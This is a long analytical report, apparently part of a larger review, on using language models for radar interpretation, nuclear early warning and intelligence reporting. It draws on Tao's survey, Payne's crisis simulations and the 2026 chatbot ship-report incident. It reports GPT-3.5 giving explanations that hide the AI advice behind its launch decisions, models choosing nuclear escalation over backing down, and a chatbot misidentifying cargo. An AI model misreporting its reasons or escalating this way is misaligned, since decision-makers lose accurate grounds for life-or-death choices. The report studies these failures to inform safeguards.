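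Staff may also use models for final verdicts less often than the interviews suggest. Thurner and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts in one security centre asked a model over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help understanding something, such as an unfamiliar command, and few of their questions concerned high-stakes decisions. But an analyst can still base a decision on a wrong explanation of a command.

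Neither the interviews nor the test by Tsegai and colleagues shows whether an analyst with a model does better than one without. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. The experiment would vary whether the model gives its reasoning, sources or confidence, to find out which of these lead analysts to trust it too much.

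## Reading radar tracks and early-warning indicators

An analyst in a security centre can often leave an alert open until somebody finds the backup schedule, but the duty officer with an unidentified aircraft 40 kilometres from the border has only minutes. The radar has given two readings of the aircraft's speed. At 250 knots it would reach the border in just over five minutes, and at 600 knots in just over two. In that time the officer has to judge what somebody intends from a series of radio echoes.

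### From an echo to a warning

A radar sends out radio pulses and uses the echoes to measure an object's distance and direction. Birds, rain and hills return echoes too, so software first filters out the ones that probably don't come from aircraft.

The software then joins successive echoes into a track, which is an estimate of one object's path, speed and heading. A typical tracking program predicts where the object will be at the next sweep and corrects the prediction when the echo arrives. If the echoes fade, as they did in the officer's log, the program may fill the gap with its prediction, so a smooth line on the screen may include predicted positions as well as measured ones. If two aircraft cross paths, the program can attach one aircraft's echoes to the other's track.

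The next step is to identify the object, using evidence such as its speed and turns, how strongly it reflects radar, its transponder code and the day's flight plans. The step after that is to infer intent, which no sensor measures. An aircraft flying straight toward a border could be attacking, lost or on a scheduled route. The last step is to decide whether to issue a warning, which depends on both the probability of a threat and the harm that a false alarm or a missed threat would do.

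As in an intrusion investigation, a guess made at one step can be passed to the next as fact. A commander who hears "hostile aircraft, 40 kilometres out" doesn't learn that the aircraft was identified as hostile only because its transponder was silent.

A language model could be used at three points in this chain. It could read the raw trace, as a list of numbers or a plotted line. It could read a summary written by the tracking software, such as "one aircraft, 250 knots, no transponder". Or it could combine that summary with the flight plans, the observer's note and the reply from the civil aviation office. A model that sees only a summary can't recover what the summary left out. Combining reports seems to suit language models best, since most of the material is text, but it also brings back all the difficulties with conflicting and dependent sources.

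Current models are too slow to do the tracking itself. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) reports that in a simulated drone defence, a call to a low-cost model took a median of 2.0 seconds and a call to a stronger one took 5.7 seconds. The software that steered the drones updated every 0.1 seconds. This delay matters less for decisions that take minutes.

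### A false alarm in 1983 and a misread track in 1988

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system raised an alert that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Messmer (2025) recounts in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought it unlikely that the Americans would attack with only five. He also knew the system was new and relatively untested. He correctly judged that the alert was probably false. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles.

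Petrov compared how likely the alert was if the attack was real and if the system was faulty. A real attack would probably have involved far more missiles, while a faulty system could have reported any number.

According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), the system had reported the attack with its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds at 50/50, yet he told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Even odds didn't justify such a definite report, though it turned out to be true. It may still have been the right thing to say, since reporting an attack could have led to nuclear war.

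Five years later, a ship's crew misread accurate sensor data. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner climbing out of Bandar Abbas on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Crew members reported that it was descending toward them, but the ship's own recordings showed a steady climb and a civil transponder code. The US Navy's investigators suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

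A person can also accept a machine's mistake. Horowitz and his co-authors describe how American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operators had the final authority to fire, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found that automation bias was one of the causes.

None of these systems used a language model, but they show that adding a person to check a machine, or the reverse, helps only if the checker looks at the evidence separately.

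### A classifier that can stay undecided

A program built only to classify aircraft can keep track of its uncertainty in a way that fluent prose does not. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes one that sorts tracks into eight types, including bombers, airliners, fighters and missiles. It analyzes flight data one second at a time and updates its estimate as more arrives.

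The program uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of handling evidence that can assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. In ordinary probability, an analyst who knows only that an aircraft is a bomber or an airliner might assign 50% to each. Another who knows that half of all such aircraft are bombers would assign the same numbers. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes the two cases by letting the first analyst assign all belief to "bomber or airliner".

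A simplified example with invented numbers shows what happens when two classifiers disagree. The first assigns 0.6 to a bomber and 0.4 to an airliner, while the second assigns 0.3 and 0.7. Multiplying the beliefs gives

both say bomber = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

both say airliner = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

they disagree = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

The standard rule discards the conflicting belief and scales up the rest, which gives an airliner 0.28 / 0.46, or 61%. Bhutia and his co-authors instead move the conflicting belief to a set such as "bomber or airliner". Here that set would receive 0.54, more than either type alone, so the program would report that the aircraft could be either.

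On simulated flights, the program identified the type correctly 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the best version using the standard rule and 81% for the best single classifier. It misclassified 251 one-second segments of bomber flights, down from 475 under the standard rule. However, the researchers count an answer as correct if the set with the most belief contains the true type. "Bomber or airliner" therefore counts as correct for an airliner, and some of the gain may come from staying undecided. Staying undecided is right when there isn't enough evidence, but the officer most needs to know whether the aircraft is a bomber or an airliner.

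The second part of the program labels the aircraft hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, based on its type and whether it is attacking. It treats an aircraft as attacking if it is pointing at the observer's aircraft and getting closer. It labels an attacking fighter hostile and an attacking airliner suspicious. If new evidence conflicts sharply with the accumulated belief, the program discards that belief and starts again, because an aircraft can change what it is doing.

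Bhutia and colleagues report 93% accuracy for intent, but they labelled the flights as attacking or non-attacking with the same geometric rules that the program receives as input. The test therefore shows that the program can reproduce their definition, which is little evidence that it can recognise what pilots intend. Under these rules, an airliner whose normal route pointed at the observer would also count as attacking.

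The flights are not very realistic either. The researchers generated 500 trajectories of 20 seconds for each type because no public data exist. In their data, both airliners and bombers fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, less than half the cruising speed of a real airliner. Adding moderate random noise to the measurements lowered accuracy in identifying type from 87.5% to 82.1%, and the highest level they tried lowered it to 72.6%. The researchers warn that the method assumes a single target and does not account for deception.

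This program takes about a hundredth of a second to process each second of flight, and anybody can inspect how much belief it assigns to each set. A language model offers neither advantage. But the program can't read a flight plan or an observer's note, and it can't identify an aircraft type that isn't on its list. An officer might reasonably use the program for the track and a language model for the documents, as long as the language model receives the result "bomber or airliner" in those words and not as "possible bomber".

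### The nearest tests of language models

The closest evidence on raw traces comes from a test of how well models describe time series, which are measurements in order of time. *Testing Time* (2025), from NSPDI, a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, compares how well 13 models recognise a description of a series, tell descriptions apart and write one. Language-only models did worst, models built for time series did better, and models that can read images did best, though imperfectly. The institute also reports that more time to reason often made the models' judgements more convoluted and less reliable, and that models had trouble expressing uncertainty.

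If this holds for radar, it would be better to show a model a plotted track than a column of numbers. Describing a track is easier than identifying the aircraft, though, and a model could correctly write "steady climb, constant heading" and still mistake the aircraft for a fighter. The crew of the Vincennes got both wrong, so the description matters too. The institute's summary gives the ranking without scores, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

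In *Enhancing Low-Altitude Airspace Security*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked a model to judge the intent of enemy drones. In a flight simulator, friendly drones with cameras and radar observed two enemy drones approaching a defended area. Other software turned the observations into text listing each drone's identifier, payload, position and velocity, along with the image classifier's confidence. The model, Qwen-vl-plus, also received a picture and background information. It replied with each drone's likely intent, a threat level, its probable next move and advice on how to respond.

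This was a demonstration, and the researchers give no accuracy figures. The radar data came directly from the simulator's own record of where the drones were, in ideal lighting, so it contained no noise. The most important question was whether the drones were hostile, and both were enemies by design, so a model that assumed hostility in every case would have done just as well.

In their design, the drones normally send only text, but they also send the image when the onboard classifier's confidence is low. This would be useful in practice because it gives the next stage more evidence in uncertain cases.

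In a simulation by Ullah and colleagues, language models directed four drones defending an area against four hostile ones. The models also had to distinguish the hostile drones from a bird and two civilian drones that flew inward in much the same way. They received each contact's position and motion as text, plus a picture of the contact. The prompt stated that not every contact was an intruder. A collision disabled a defender, so chasing a bird could weaken the defence. The researchers tested five kinds of team, each from five starting positions.

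The stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, lost no defenders to birds or civilian drones in either of its two teams. As commander, it sent a defender after a bird or civilian drone in only 2 of the 361 decision rounds in which it saw any. It still attacked real intruders, and one team destroyed all 20 while the other destroyed 14 of 20. The three teams run by the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 12 of their 60 defenders, 11 of them to civilian drones. In the team where that model could rule out a contact completely, it did so for civilian drones in only 3% of its answers.

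These results are encouraging for the stronger model, but clear reference photographs of each kind of object made the task easy, as did sensors that had no noise and missed nothing within their field of view. An officer reading a radar track has no such photographs. The civilian drone losses are more relevant because they show that a model may treat a harmless object as hostile even when the evidence is good.

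None of these experiments tested whether a language model could correctly identify aircraft from realistic, ambiguous radar data. They don't show how often a current model would raise a false alarm or miss an attacker on such data, or whether it would report that a track was insufficient. The strong results on clear photographs don't answer these questions.

### Twenty-five indicators and a wrong recommendation

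One older experiment did use ambiguous warning signs, though it presented them as text rather than radar data. The models it tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now outdated. In *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao tested whether people and models would follow a machine's advice when it contradicted the evidence in front of them, which Petrov had not done.

For an undergraduate thesis, Tao presented 113 people with five imaginary nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis had 25 early-warning indicators. Some were reassuring, such as a report of no abnormalities, and others were alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications that might mean a switch to secret channels. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the probability of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

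One of the three groups saw only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments that Tao had written but that they believed came from a specialised language model. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. For one of these two groups, the assessments were roughly right all four times, while the other group received one clearly unreasonable warning about a low-risk situation.

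In the fifth crisis, the indicators didn't look especially dangerous, but the supposed AI put the probability of an attack at 67% and recommended a first strike. Among people whose AI had always been right, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail. The first group also gave higher estimates of the risk, so the advice changed how they judged the threat as well as what they did.

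Tao then put the two models through the same survey, ten times in each condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI that had always been right, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Tao reports a significant effect for both models, but the GPT-4 result is less certain than it looks. If advice made no difference, the four launches in these 20 GPT-4 runs would all fall in the same condition about 9% of the time.

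Given the same indicators, the models also tended to rate the danger higher than people did, with significantly higher average estimates in three of the five crises. Across all five, GPT-3.5 launched significantly more often than people. GPT-4 also launched more often, but the difference was not significant in Tao's corrected test. GPT-3.5 also seemed to have a lower threshold, tending to launch once its estimate passed about 54%, compared with about 61% for GPT-4 and for people.

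GPT-3.5's explanations for its launches may be the most troubling result. In five of its nine launches, the explanation omitted the AI's advice and described the indicators themselves as dangerous, even though GPT-3.5 had never launched on those indicators alone. An officer reading such an explanation would have thought GPT-3.5's confidence came from its own assessment of the evidence, and might have counted the AI's warning and GPT-3.5's as two independent warnings.

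Some of the people who followed the advice may not have made a mistake. A source that has been right four times out of four deserves some trust, particularly from people who know little about the subject, and 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise. Tao also had no group that received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiment can't separate automation bias from a general willingness to believe advisers.

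### Choosing to escalate is not the same as misreading

A decision to launch in Tao's survey could come from overestimating the threat or from a greater willingness to strike at a given level of threat. The survey recorded both the threat estimate and the decision, which makes it possible to distinguish the two causes. Two larger studies from 2026 mostly test the decision.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. Both sides made nuclear threats or took similar steps in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose a concession. (King's College London's *King's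 study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also quotes 95% for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, but the paper's main results give that figure for mutual signalling.)

A model can escalate in this game without misunderstanding the situation. In one game, Claude correctly described a spiral in which any further step risked catastrophe, then ordered an expanded nuclear campaign because it thought backing down would look weak and put its reputation ahead of that danger.

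The predictions are closer to threat assessment, and the models erred in different directions. On a scale that ran up to 1,000 for full-scale nuclear war, GPT-5.2's predictions of its opponents' moves were 43 points too low on average, while Gemini's were 55 points too high. Claude's errors averaged out to only 6 points, although its individual predictions could still be far wrong. Underestimating an opponent could lead to a missed threat, and overestimating one could lead to a false alarm, but predicting an opponent's next move is a different task from interpreting sensor data.

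Payne also built in accidents, which come nearest to an ambiguous signal. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent saw the action but not that it was accidental. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. The reasoning Payne quotes comes from models whose own actions had been changed and who were planning around how the accident would look, so it doesn't show how often their opponents mistook an accident for a deliberate attack. Those opponents had no direct evidence that an action was accidental, and since accidents were rare on any given turn, assuming intent was usually the better guess.

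Even a reader of the results can confuse accident with intent. Payne writes in the notes on individual games that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, but explains in the main text that the model chose less extreme actions, which the accident rule raised to the maximum.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses 151 written scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, with no opponent or sensors. The researchers varied which country was making the decision, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked eight models every resulting question five times, for about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers don't treat any of these choices as correct.

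The share of escalation answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, although every model chose actual use in under 2% of its answers. Averaged over the models, the share was 31% when the adviser served North Korea and 10% when it served the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and the same action may suit one better than another.

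The researchers' most useful finding for an officer is that the models often answered the same question differently when asked again. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models showed only a slight preference for particular positions, so order probably explains little of the variation. Anyone who asks once and gets a firm recommendation may be seeing just one of several answers the model could have given.

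The benchmark barely measures whether a model would notice missing evidence, because its scenarios state the situation as fact and the list of choices doesn't include asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. This suggests a fixed list can make a model look more decided than it would be if it could answer freely.

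### The case for AI in early warning

The main argument for using AI in early warning is that it could give people more time. Messmer points out that AI can find patterns faster than a person and analyse more data, which could leave leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. Horowitz and his co-authors similarly argue that automation in general, with good design and training, could make nuclear operations more reliable and reduce accidents.

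Iran Air 655 suggests a modest version of this. When crew members reported that the aircraft was descending, the ship already had altitude readings that showed it climbing. A program that compared spoken reports with the recorded track could have pointed out the contradiction without identifying the aircraft or guessing its intent. A language model might similarly help the duty officer by pointing out that nobody has attached the flight plans.

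The argument is weaker when the machine itself classifies events as attacks. Messmer notes that there is little data from nuclear crises and that peacetime data may be a poor guide to them. Developers have no real nuclear attacks to test a system on, so they can't measure how often it would miss one, nor can they properly measure its false alarms without realistic crisis data. A faster system also saves no time if officers spend the extra minutes disproving its alarms.

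Training might help people use such a system sensibly. In Tao's survey, one visible failure was enough to bring launches back to the level of the group without an AI. But the final crisis tested only a false alarm. Participants who had learned to distrust the machine never faced a crisis in which it was right and the indicators looked harmless, so they might have ignored a real attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after a mistake faster than in a person. Training officers only on the machine's false alarms could therefore make them less likely to launch by mistake but more likely to dismiss a real attack. The training would also have to include true warnings that look doubtful at first.

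## How a wrong reading reaches decision-makers: the Chinese ship report of 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off. According to four unnamed sources, the report was wrong and the error had come from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, made the episode public. This was a real incident, unlike the imaginary crises in Tao's survey.

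### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting by the Hawaii-based US Special Operations Command Pacific on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals), and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

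Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* says that two of CNN's sources described armed personnel getting ready to board the ship, and that others confirmed American aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They then called off the operation.

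Perfil reports that the officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies there, while most other accounts say only that they looked more closely at the report. Perfil's version is more plausible, because rereading a well-written report would probably not have revealed what was on the ship, but it is not well established.

### What nobody outside knows

The whole account rests on those four people. Retellings around the world quoted them as saying that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war". Most attribute both phrases to one source, but The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes them to two. The four sources also may not be independent, since they could all have heard the story at the same briefing.

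The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. A Defense Department official later replied to The Daily Beast for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The official declined to comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, but said that the department was committed to "rigorous verification" of its intelligence.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The ship's name, the exact date and the wording of the analyst's question aren't public either. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says nobody knows whether the analyst used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If so, the choice between an internal and a commercial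 tool matters more for secrecy than for accuracy.

Accounts also differ on who combined the sources. In most retellings, including Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with signals intelligence held by the government. In The Indian Express, the analyst fed the chatbot a mixture of the two. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, writes that the analyst used the chatbot to combine them.

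These three descriptions may be of the same event, but they suggest different failures. If the chatbot searched government databases itself, the analyst may never have seen the intercepts, and the chatbot could have picked up a record about a different ship. If the analyst pasted the material in, the analyst had the evidence on screen and could have checked the answer against it much more easily.

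An outsider also cannot tell whether the chatbot invented a fact or read too much into a real one. If the manifest listed vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and many ordinary factories need, the chatbot would have read too much into the entry by calling them weapons components. If the manifest listed only furniture, the chatbot would have made the components up. The words "entirely false" fit both cases, and they would also fit if the analyst had asked a leading question and the chatbot had given the answer the question suggested.

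Many retellings settle on one of these explanations anyway. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* states that the chatbot "made up a conclusion", and others call the error a hallucination. They may be right, but nothing public shows it, and the remedy depends on which kind of error occurred. A clerk with the manifest could quickly catch the error if the chatbot had turned furniture into centrifuges, but if it had read too much into a real pump, the person checking would need to know who buys such pumps.

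Human analysts have also made the second kind of mistake. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were meant for uranium centrifuges. The tubes were real, but Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets. Specialists at the US Department of Energy doubted the centrifuge explanation at the time, but their doubts carried little weight in the case for war.

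### How the doubt disappears

The table follows the vacuum pumps through the four handovers. All of the wording is invented, because the real documents are secret.

| Stage | What it might contain | What the next reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Could anything on this manifest be for a nuclear programme?" | That the analyst asked only about the alarming explanation |
| Chatbot's answer | "The pumps are consistent with a uranium enrichment programme." | How many harmless cargoes include the same pumps |
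| Formatted report | "The vessel is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme." | That a chatbot made the connection |
| Order | "Intercept and board the vessel." | Any of the evidence |

The chatbot in this example is right that the pumps are consistent with enrichment, but they are also consistent with a food factory. Suppose one in 10,000 such cargoes belongs to a weapons programme, and these pumps appear in 90% of those cargoes and 5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, finding the pumps raises the probability of a weapons programme from 0.01% to about 0.18%. A reader can't tell from the phrase "consistent with" whether the probability is 0.18% or 90%, and is likely to think it is closer to 90%.

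The second use of AI carried risks even though the analyst only wanted the answer in the right format. A model that receives one sentence about pumps and a template for an intelligence report cannot restore the harmless explanations that the first answer left out. It can also easily drop a hedge, much as the tools tested by Hagar and colleagues presented a senator's opinion as fact. It is unknown whether the chatbot in the ship case hedged at all.

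The standard format also affects readers because military decision-makers are used to treating this kind of document as reliable, as Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out. This trust made some sense when a finished report took a trained person hours to write, because its polish was weak evidence that somebody had worked through the material. A chatbot can produce an equally polished report in seconds from a single bad answer. Polish will probably become an even less reliable sign of careful work. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director expected "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

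If the analyst's answer and the finished report both stay in circulation, someone who finds them may also mistake them for separate confirmations, although they come from one source.

A commander who thinks the report is 60% likely to be true would give the boarding party the same order as one who is certain of it. The order can't convey that doubt, so whoever decides what to do has to account for it first. Under the cost rule for warnings, if wrongly boarding a Chinese ship does three times as much harm as letting a real shipment through, boarding is justified only when the probability of a real shipment is above 75%. Checking the manifest does far less harm. If missing a real shipment does 99 times as much harm as the delay for a check, the check is justified at any probability above 1%. A weak report could therefore have been a good reason to check again or follow the ship, but a very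 bad reason to board it.

Claims about the episode also grew stronger in news coverage, which can happen without a chatbot. One source said the report almost started a war, and The New Republic wrote that it "almost started World War III". Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* leaves the boarding that sources described out of its headline, and the article says the military nearly attacked the ship. Perfil is more careful, and notes that there isn't enough public evidence to say whether a boarding would have led to a clash.

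Speed makes each of these steps worse. CNN's sources said analysts have been under pressure to produce and share reports faster since AI tools arrived. The policy behind the tools also favours speed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy that aims to give leading models to the department's three million military and civilian staff, at all classification levels. Different parts of the government use different tools, and CNN's sources said there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

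### Why people accept a confident answer

The analyst could have stopped the error at the first handover by doubting the answer. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that some of CNN's sources think younger analysts, who grew up with AI tools, are especially likely to trust them without enough questioning. That is an impression from colleagues, and nobody has published this analyst's age.

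*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) suggests that knowledge of AI may matter more than age. In the experiment, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a national-security setting, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course on AI tools could therefore make an analyst more likely to over-rely on them. However, the participants were members of the public, and an experienced analyst may behave differently.

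The wording of an answer can also affect how far people rely on it. In *Humans Overrely on Overconfident Language Models, Across Languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied five languages and found that models often used confident phrases even in wrong answers, and that the risk of people relying on them too much was high in every language. Models hedged most in Japanese and sounded most certain in German and Mandarin, but participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. If allied forces pass along a report in translation, "probably" may affect readers of the two versions differently.

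Hedges can help when readers notice them. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search tool. When the tool opened its answers with a first-person hedge, such as the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more answers right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect, too small to be statistically reliable. Intelligence reports normally use impersonal language, so any hedge that remains after formatting may be the less helpful kind.

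Good advice can also make people worse at judging when they are wrong. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested five models on reasoning problems. All five overestimated their chance of being right, by 20% to 60%. People were about as accurate as the more advanced models and much less overconfident. When people saw a model's advice, their accuracy rose, but their overconfidence more than doubled.

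An invented example shows why both results matter. An analyst working alone answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and is 68% confident on average. With a model's help, the analyst gets 70 right and is 88% confident. The analyst makes ten fewer mistakes, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 8 points to 18. With the model, the analyst expects 12 mistakes and makes 30, compared with 32 expected and 40 made when working alone.

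Which of these effects matters more depends on the job. When an analyst has to answer every question and nobody can check the answers, the model helps because it raises accuracy. But if the analyst can choose which answers to check before sending them on, the extra confidence does harm because the analyst will check fewer of them. The ship report was a case of the second kind, since somebody could have consulted the manifest.

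Readers further up the chain are also overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed the probability estimates of some 2,000 national security officials, mostly from NATO members and their partners, and found them heavily overconfident. Two minutes of training reduced the problem, and this training is far simpler than the methods researchers have tried on models. That doesn't mean the effect lasts for months, or that it holds when aircraft are already in the air. The officials also judged survey statements without a chatbot's advice, so the study leaves open whether the same training would offset the extra confidence that Sun and colleagues measured.

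### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, soon called for an inquiry into the ship report in a letter to Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They wanted inspectors general to have unrestricted access to this case and any others not yet public, according to CNN, which obtained the letter and is cited in Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). News coverage up to early October 2026 does not report that an investigation has begun.

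Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes the senators' cautious phrase "potential AI-hallucination" and notes that the material they released doesn't independently establish the failures. The senators also asked about an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated geographical data. The cause is disputed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former officials and others who hold people responsible. In each case, an inspector would have to distinguish three possible faults: the model misread good data, the model correctly read bad data, or a person ignored a warning about either.

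Under the standards requested in the letter, no published intelligence report would contain an AI-generated error. Analysts can't reach that goal if they use AI at all, but four procedures could bring them closer to it.

One safeguard is to link every claim in a report to its source. A link from "nuclear components" to the line in the manifest would have let any reader compare the two. But in *Verifiable by Construction*, the models' clinical claims often went beyond the quotations attached to them. A genuine quotation about pumps beside a claim about weapons might even reassure a hurried reader. The study did not test whether busy readers open the links and notice such gaps. Some recipients of a military report may also lack permission to see the intercepts behind it.

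Agencies could also label AI-generated text. The officials in the ship case seem to have learned about the chatbot only when they looked into the report, and with a label they would have known from the start. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed labelled headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered trust in true headlines as well as false ones. In an intelligence office, the same reaction would prevent some false alarms but also lead analysts to miss some real threats.

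If agencies build AI into all their software, a plain "AI-generated" label would also soon appear on almost everything. A label describing what the AI did would be more useful. Readers would have reason to check the wording if the label were "AI formatted this report" and the cargo if it were "AI identified the cargo." The ship report would have needed both labels. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers treat them differently.

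Independent review is better supported by evidence, though mostly from computer security. In the alert test by Tsegai and colleagues, a model did more harm than good when it reviewed its own decisions, while a system with a separate reviewer missed far fewer attacks. That system differed in other ways too, so the reviewer may not account for all of the improvement. A second model is also an imperfect reviewer because different models often make the same mistake.

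A human check caught the error in the ship case, but very late, and cases in which nobody checked are much less likely to become public. This case is therefore weak evidence that the system works. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. For a review to be independent, the reviewer needs the manifest and the intercepts, not only the finished report, and should form a view of the cargo before seeing the chatbot's. This takes time, but not necessarily much when a report contains one decisive claim, as this one did.

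The last procedure is to state a level of confidence. American analysts are already supposed to say how likely a judgement is, explain how good the sources are, and keep facts apart from assumptions under Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in its current form in 2015. It isn't public whether the ship report did any of this. Outside intelligence, the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues shows that expressed doubt can reduce readers' reliance on wrong answers.

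Most models overstate their confidence, and an analyst who has just read a model's answer is likely to be overconfident too. The Soviet satellite system that Petrov doubted in 1983 had reported its false attack at the highest confidence level. A stated confidence of 90% is useful only if somebody has checked how often earlier 90% judgements were correct, and for weapons shipments there may be too few confirmed cases to do that.

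None of these tests followed a claim from a question to an order. An agency could do this in a training exercise. It would plant known errors in some manifests and genuine weapons components in others, then let analysts work with their usual chatbots. It would have to count both the false reports that reached the commander and the true ones that the safeguards stopped.
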